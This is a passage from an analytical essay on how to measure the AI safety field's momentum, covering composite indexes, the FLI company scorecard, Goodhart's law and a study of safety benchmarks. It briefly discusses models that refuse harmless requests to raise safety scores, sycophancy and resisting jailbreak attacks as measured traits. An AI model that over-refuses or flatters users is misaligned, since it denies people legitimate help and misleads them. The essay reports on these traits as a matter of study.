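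Absorption, in which companies and governments hire safety researchers and adopt their methods, is harder to judge. Cowen sees the useful part of the movement becoming ordinary engineering, while the LessWrong author sees a field that can no longer criticise its largest employer freely. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher quoted in Transformer, expressed the worry through a comparison: if people deeply concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Supporters of Anthropic would reply that someone was going to build these systems, so it is better for worried people to be among the builders. The disagreement is about whether safety researchers can stop a release that their employer wants, and outsiders rarely see such cases.

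Finally, many of these writers have a stake in the answer. Cowen opposed the pause letter from the start, so its failure vindicated him. Fournes needs supporters to believe that action now will make a difference. Alfour was reporting his own group's results. The Cato Institute wants light regulation and would prefer the election not to be a mandate for more. Their arguments may still be sound, but each writer reached a predictable conclusion, so a reader learns little from the conclusion alone.

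Statements that go against a writer's interest are more informative. The LessWrong author admitted that a plan they had helped to design had largely failed. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works with technology companies, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message on AI had really turned off voters. (Lobbyists can also profit from alarming their clients, so even this isn't wholly against her interest.)

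The commentators don't divide neatly into hopeful supporters and pessimistic critics. Cowen, a critic, was pessimistic about the movement but optimistic about the safety of AI. Fournes thinks the movement has the chance it hoped for and that the danger is extreme. Leicht wants the cause to succeed but has been one of the sharpest critics of its tactics, while McCoy sees Leicht's caution as a refusal to do politics at all. In the comments under the LessWrong series, people who share the author's fears argued about whether the field was still independent, whose plan had failed and whether public anger at AI would help.

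## Problems in combining the indicators

Most people who announced the rise or fall of AI safety relied on one or two kinds of evidence. Combining all the indicators seems better, but it has two problems. Some indicators rise together because they have the same cause, and any way of adding them up depends on a judgement about which matters most.

### Indicators that share a cause

Suppose a foundation doubles its grants in 2026. Its grantees hire people in 2027, and the new staff publish papers in 2028. An observer who tracks funding, headcount and publications will see each rise in turn, although one decision caused all three increases.

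A standard formula shows how little such indicators add to one another. If the errors in n indicators are equally large, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the average of the indicators is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three indicators with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.15 independent ones (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.8)). Nobody knows the real correlations for AI safety, and a few years of annual figures are not enough to estimate them.

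Some of the dependence comes from how analysts make their estimates. McAleese estimated company spending from the size of each safety team, so a 20% increase in his headcount estimate would raise his spending estimate by 20%. He also judged the size of company teams partly from their publications. A company that published more could therefore appear to have hired more people and spent more money without doing either.

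The link between grants and papers is looser than in the invented example. Most of the 2026 safety papers in the three-conference count had no visible link to established safety organisations or funders, so the growth in papers is partly separate evidence from the growth in grants. But both could still stem from the release of ChatGPT, which worried donors and gave computer scientists something new to study.

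Political indicators also move together. The Hugging Face break-in led to a Senate hearing, a California lawsuit and months of news coverage. Counting these as three signs of a stronger movement partly counts the same security failure three times.

### What the weights decide

Suppose that in one year the field's funding rises by 100%, its headcount rises by 20% and its policy influence falls by 40%. An analyst who wants a single number has to decide how much each change counts:

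| | Change | Equal weights | Weights that favour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | +100% | 33.3% | 15% |
| Headcount | +20% | 33.3% | 15% |
| Policy influence | −40% | 33.3% | 70% |
| Combined index | | +27% | −10% |

Equal weights are reasonable for someone who has no strong view about which indicator matters most, and the other set is reasonable for someone who values money and staff mainly because they can change what governments do. If funding and headcount share the remaining weight equally, the index turns negative once policy's weight exceeds 60%. Data about the field cannot show whether 60% is too much.

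Choosing equal weights is also a judgement. Funding and headcount both measure resources, so if they are two of three equally weighted indicators, resources make up two-thirds of the index. Splitting headcount into technical and non-technical staff would raise that share to three-quarters if all four indicators were weighted equally.

The result also depends on the formula. Some indexes multiply their components instead of adding them, so a good score on one makes up less easily for a bad score on another. If one indicator doubles, another rises by 20% and policy influence falls by 40%, an equally weighted index rises by 27% when the components are added but by only 13% when they are multiplied (the cube root of 2 × 1.2 × 0.6). Both methods also require the analyst to invent a unit for policy influence before calculating how much it has changed.

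Development economists have argued about the same problem for years. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2012) used the term "mashup index" for a composite whose design has little basis in theory or established practice, so its producer is free to make most of the choices. In Oxfam's *World Bank research director critiques the new UN poverty index*, he compared such an index to adding apples and oranges without knowing their relative price. Economists can add up a household's consumption because, under certain conditions, market prices provide the weights, but no such prices exist for weighting the number of safety researchers against Senate votes.

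The choice of weights can matter a great deal. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines health, education and income. *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness* tested countries' improvements on that index between 1980 and 2013 and found that more than two-thirds were not robust to a set of alternative weights.

The argument for a composite is that people find one number easier to follow than a dozen. The OECD publishes composites for this reason, but acknowledges that users often misinterpret a composite when they can't see how it was built. Decancq and Lugo's *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* recommends making the weights explicit so the public can examine them. Ravallion discusses a simpler alternative, a "dashboard" that shows each component separately. A dashboard suits AI safety better because people disagree so much about what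 the field is for. It would also show a 40% fall in policy influence, which a composite could hide.

### A scorecard for companies

The best-known published scorecard in this area, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine AI companies rather than measuring the field's momentum. It uses 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company in the domains they know about. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

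In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. It led in five of the six domains, so its first place doesn't depend much on the weights, but its C+ does. Its grade for existential safety, meaning its preparation for extreme risks from future systems, was a D+, which is more useful than the overall grade to a reader who cares mainly about extinction. Further down, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, so almost any change to the weights could reverse their order.

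Each domain has equal weight in the final score, but each expert decides how much the indicators within a domain count. One expert may care most about whether a company has a plan for halting deployment, and another about how clearly it publishes its rules. This lets the experts use their expertise, but it also means that outsiders can't recalculate a grade.

Of the eight companies that also appeared in the previous edition, four received a lower grade, one a higher grade and three the same grade. The lower grades may reflect worse conduct. Reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this as the main finding. But the institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and recruited a new reviewer, which may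 have affected the grades too.

An average of the companies' scores would be a poor measure of the safety field's influence. The nine scores average 1.27, or 1.39 without Mistral, which had no grade in the previous edition. Adding one weak company therefore lowers the average by 0.12 even if no company changes its conduct. Company grades could also fall in a year when the field hires more researchers and publishes more papers. This seems to have happened in the first half of 2026, when companies loosened their pledges while safety's share of conference papers rose.

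### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If donors start funding groups by how many papers they publish, for example, the groups have a reason to split one good paper into three weak ones. The paper count then rises and is no longer a good guide to how much the groups have discovered.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four versions of the problem that Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished. All four could affect a measure of AI safety:

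- The measure includes some luck or error, so choosing the highest scorers partly selects the lucky ones. A group with an unusually productive year may be no better than its neighbours.
- The measure works in the normal range but fails at the extremes. Ten more researchers may help a team of 20, while 500 more would leave it with nobody to supervise them.
- The measure and the goal share a cause, and changing the measure does nothing to the goal. Serious researchers may often describe themselves as working on AI safety, but persuading other people to use the label produces no research.
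- Someone deliberately games the measure, for example by relabelling staff.

The harm this does depends on how large the gap between the measure and the goal can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on how likely very large gaps are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap is unrelated to the goal, and also find an example of harm when very large gaps are fairly likely.

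One large error can distort a ranking more than many small ones. For example, if 100 companies report the size of their safety teams and each figure is wrong by two or three people, the company ranked first very probably has one of the largest teams. But if 99 report honestly and one has relabelled 500 engineers as safety staff, that company will rank first. A donor or regulator who then rewards it will encourage others to relabel their staff too.

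Most AI safety indicators have not been formal targets for long, so past figures may be more reliable than future ones. The risk of unreliable figures will grow if funders, journalists or regulators start to reward particular numbers.

### Safetywashing and the 2024 benchmark study

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for AI models. In 2024, researchers led by the Center for AI Safety found that many scores on safety benchmarks would have risen without any safety research. A rising score may therefore not be an outcome of the field's work, even though it measures the models themselves rather than the field's funding or papers.

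Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a method for finding the direction in which the models differ most, to give each one a single capability score. For chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the ordinary tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed:

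| Benchmark | A high score means the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, with automated attacks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −42.8% |
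| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tested were closely correlated with capability. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams with much the same purpose, have a correlation of 81.5%. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety.

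The paper calls this safetywashing, defined as presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other abilities. This can happen without dishonesty. Readers may assume that a paper is about safety because a safety team wrote it, companies like to look responsible, and researchers have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety when they apply for grants. The grant incentive matters for measuring momentum because more safety funding could increase the number of papers labelled "safety" faster than the amount of safety research.

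A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If larger models are less likely to repeat false medical advice, their users are safer, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation only weakens the case for crediting safety researchers. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a badly designed test can also be unrelated to capability.

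Their models are now old, and they studied only some of the benchmarks that researchers use today. Later work has found other reasons to distrust a single safety score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for already defined risks and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. These rates count a rude answer and a dangerous one as equal failures.

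*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge's main score is the harmonic mean of two numbers, the share of unsafe records that the model catches and the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its score is 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

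The same study nearly produced a false finding of a trade-off. Among the first seven models, those that did better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, a test of whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 for those seven models but +0.02 for 18. Data series on the AI safety field often have about seven annual figures, so a strong correlation between two of them could easily be due to chance.

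*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight benchmarks and concluded that they measure at least three abilities: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A single "safety" factor explained 47% of the differences between models, while three factors explained 77%. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and one rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused more requests of every kind could therefore raise its average score while becoming less useful. The invented momentum index is similarly skewed when it counts resources twice and influence once.

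Stanford HAI counts the spread of new safety benchmarks as one sign that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing. The number of benchmarks is a fair measure of activity, but it is weak evidence of whether models are getting safer.

### Who does the measuring

Most people who measure the AI safety field have some interest in the result, because few others would take the trouble. It is often hard to tell which result would suit them. A non-profit may describe the field as tiny and neglected when applying for a grant, then report rapid growth to show that the money was well spent. A campaigner may tell volunteers that they are winning and donors that time is running out. Opponents can call the movement dead to discourage politicians from joining it, or describe it as a powerful, well-funded lobby to raise money for their own side.

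Funders and training programmes benefit when the figures they report look good. Coefficient Giving would look bad if its larger commitments were achieving little, and MATS needs high placement rates to attract applicants and donors.

An organisation's interests can also affect how it designs a measure. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and its index scores companies partly on whether they have endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The index also counts whether a company answered the institute's survey. The four companies that did not answer (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the four lowest scores. Companies with poor practices may be less willing to describe them, or the reviewers may have marked these companies down because there was less evidence to read. Readers can't tell from the published grades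 which explanation is correct.

None of this is a good reason to discard the figures. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and survey responses, so a critic can regrade the companies. Ren and colleagues found that tests built on HarmBench were not closely tied to capability. Several of the researchers had helped to create HarmBench, but they released their code, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A figure deserves less trust if its producer has a stake in it and nobody else can check what it counts, which years it covers or how it was calculated.

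### Did the movement die in May 2024?

Enough time has passed to test Cowen's claim that the AI safety movement died in May 2024. "Died" is vague but must mean more than a bad year. A fair reading is that the movement would keep losing influence and not regain it.

An observer could have written down in May 2024 what would count for or against that reading. Filling in the last column would then have been a matter of looking up the figures:

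| Indicator | For the claim | Against the claim | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Donors abandon campaigns and policy work | They keep giving or give more | Coefficient's research and fieldbuilding commitments doubled in 2025; Public First had raised $80M by June 2026 |
| Publication share | Very little either way | Very little either way | 1.5% of papers at three conferences in 2023, 6.1% in 2025 |
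| Headcount | Fewer people in governance and advocacy | More people | About 100 FTEs in 2022 and 500 in 2025, partly because the later list was broader |
| Law | Governments repeal safety rules and pass no new ones | New binding rules take effect | Both happened |
| Public attention | AI stays near the bottom of voters' concerns | AI rises and stays higher | A sharp rise in September 2026; too early to know if it will last |

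The strongest-looking growth in the table is almost irrelevant. Cowen expected research to survive the movement, as he wrote on Marginal Revolution. Evidence can help to decide between two claims only if it is more likely under one of them. Suppose an observer in 2024 thought there was a 90% chance that safety papers would increase if the movement was dying, and a 90% chance if it was not:

likelihood ratio = 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1

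A ratio of 1 means the increase should not change the observer's opinion. Most of Coefficient's commitments have the same weakness, because they paid for research, security and training.

Public First's $80 million is more relevant because it paid for political work. If the observer had put the chance of such a fund at 5% in a dying movement and 30% in a living one (both figures are invented), the ratio would be 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or one-sixth, which is fairly strong evidence against the claim. But half of the money came from Anthropic, so the fund shows that the movement had a rich backer rather than many supporters.

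Growth in non-technical staff also counts against the claim, even after allowing for the 2025 list's broader scope. Twenty of the organisations listed began in 2023 or later, and a dying movement would be unlikely to attract so many founders. Some may have started before May 2024, and a few do governance research rather than advocacy.

The evidence from law and policy depends heavily on when the test ends:

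| If the test ends in | Main developments since May 2024 | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Looks plausible |
| February 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order; the United States and Britain decline to sign the Paris declaration | Looks right |
| December 2025 | The Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws by 99 to 1; California passes SB 53 | Looks doubtful |
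| June 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause pledge; Colorado weakens its AI law | Unclear |
| December 2026 | The EU gains enforcement powers; the FTC demands documents; California sues OpenAI; Congress still passes no safety law | Looks wrong |

An observer in February 2025 had good reason to think Cowen was right. Cowen correctly saw that Washington cared more about speeding AI up than about restraining it, and this remained broadly true for two years. But he was wrong to treat the movement's loss of influence as permanent. By December 2026 the movement had more allies in Congress, more money for elections and more state laws to defend than in May 2024.

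Soares, Kokotajlo and the Future of Life Institute were active before May 2024 and still active in autumn 2026, so it would be odd to say that one movement had died and an unrelated one had replaced it. A defender of Cowen could reply that the Hugging Face break-in, rather than campaigners, revived the issue. That may be right, but a movement doesn't have to cause the events that help it.

Cowen's more careful claim, that the movement probably peaked in March 2023, is harder to test. No pollster seems to have asked the same question about the importance of AI throughout the period, and there is no common unit for comparing a pause letter with a lawsuit. The events of late 2026 look larger than those of spring 2023 because some of them place legal demands on companies, but another analyst could weigh the events differently.

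### How to write a testable claim

Cowen could have avoided much of the argument over his column by defining the movement, choosing a measure and naming an end date. A claim of growth or decline needs a specified population, a rule for what counts, a measure, a denominator, a period and a threshold.

For example, someone might predict that AI will fade as a political issue in the United States during 2027. Shor's polling gives a starting point, since it placed AI 22nd of 39 issues in the week after Coxon resigned:

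| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | American voters |
| Boundary | "AI" as worded in Shor's list, without data centres or electricity prices |
| Measure | AI's rank by importance |
| Denominator | The same 39 issues |
| Period | September 2026 compared with the average for September to November 2027 |
| Threshold | True if AI ranks 30th or lower; false if it ranks 22nd or higher; otherwise undecided |

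The threshold is set at 30th because the 2026 figure comes from a week of exceptional news coverage, and AI would probably slip a few places even if the movement stayed strong. A critic who counted any fall below 22nd as a decline would almost certainly find one, while a supporter who compared 2027 with a quiet month in 2025 would probably find growth. Fixing the dates and the threshold in advance prevents both from choosing them after seeing the result.
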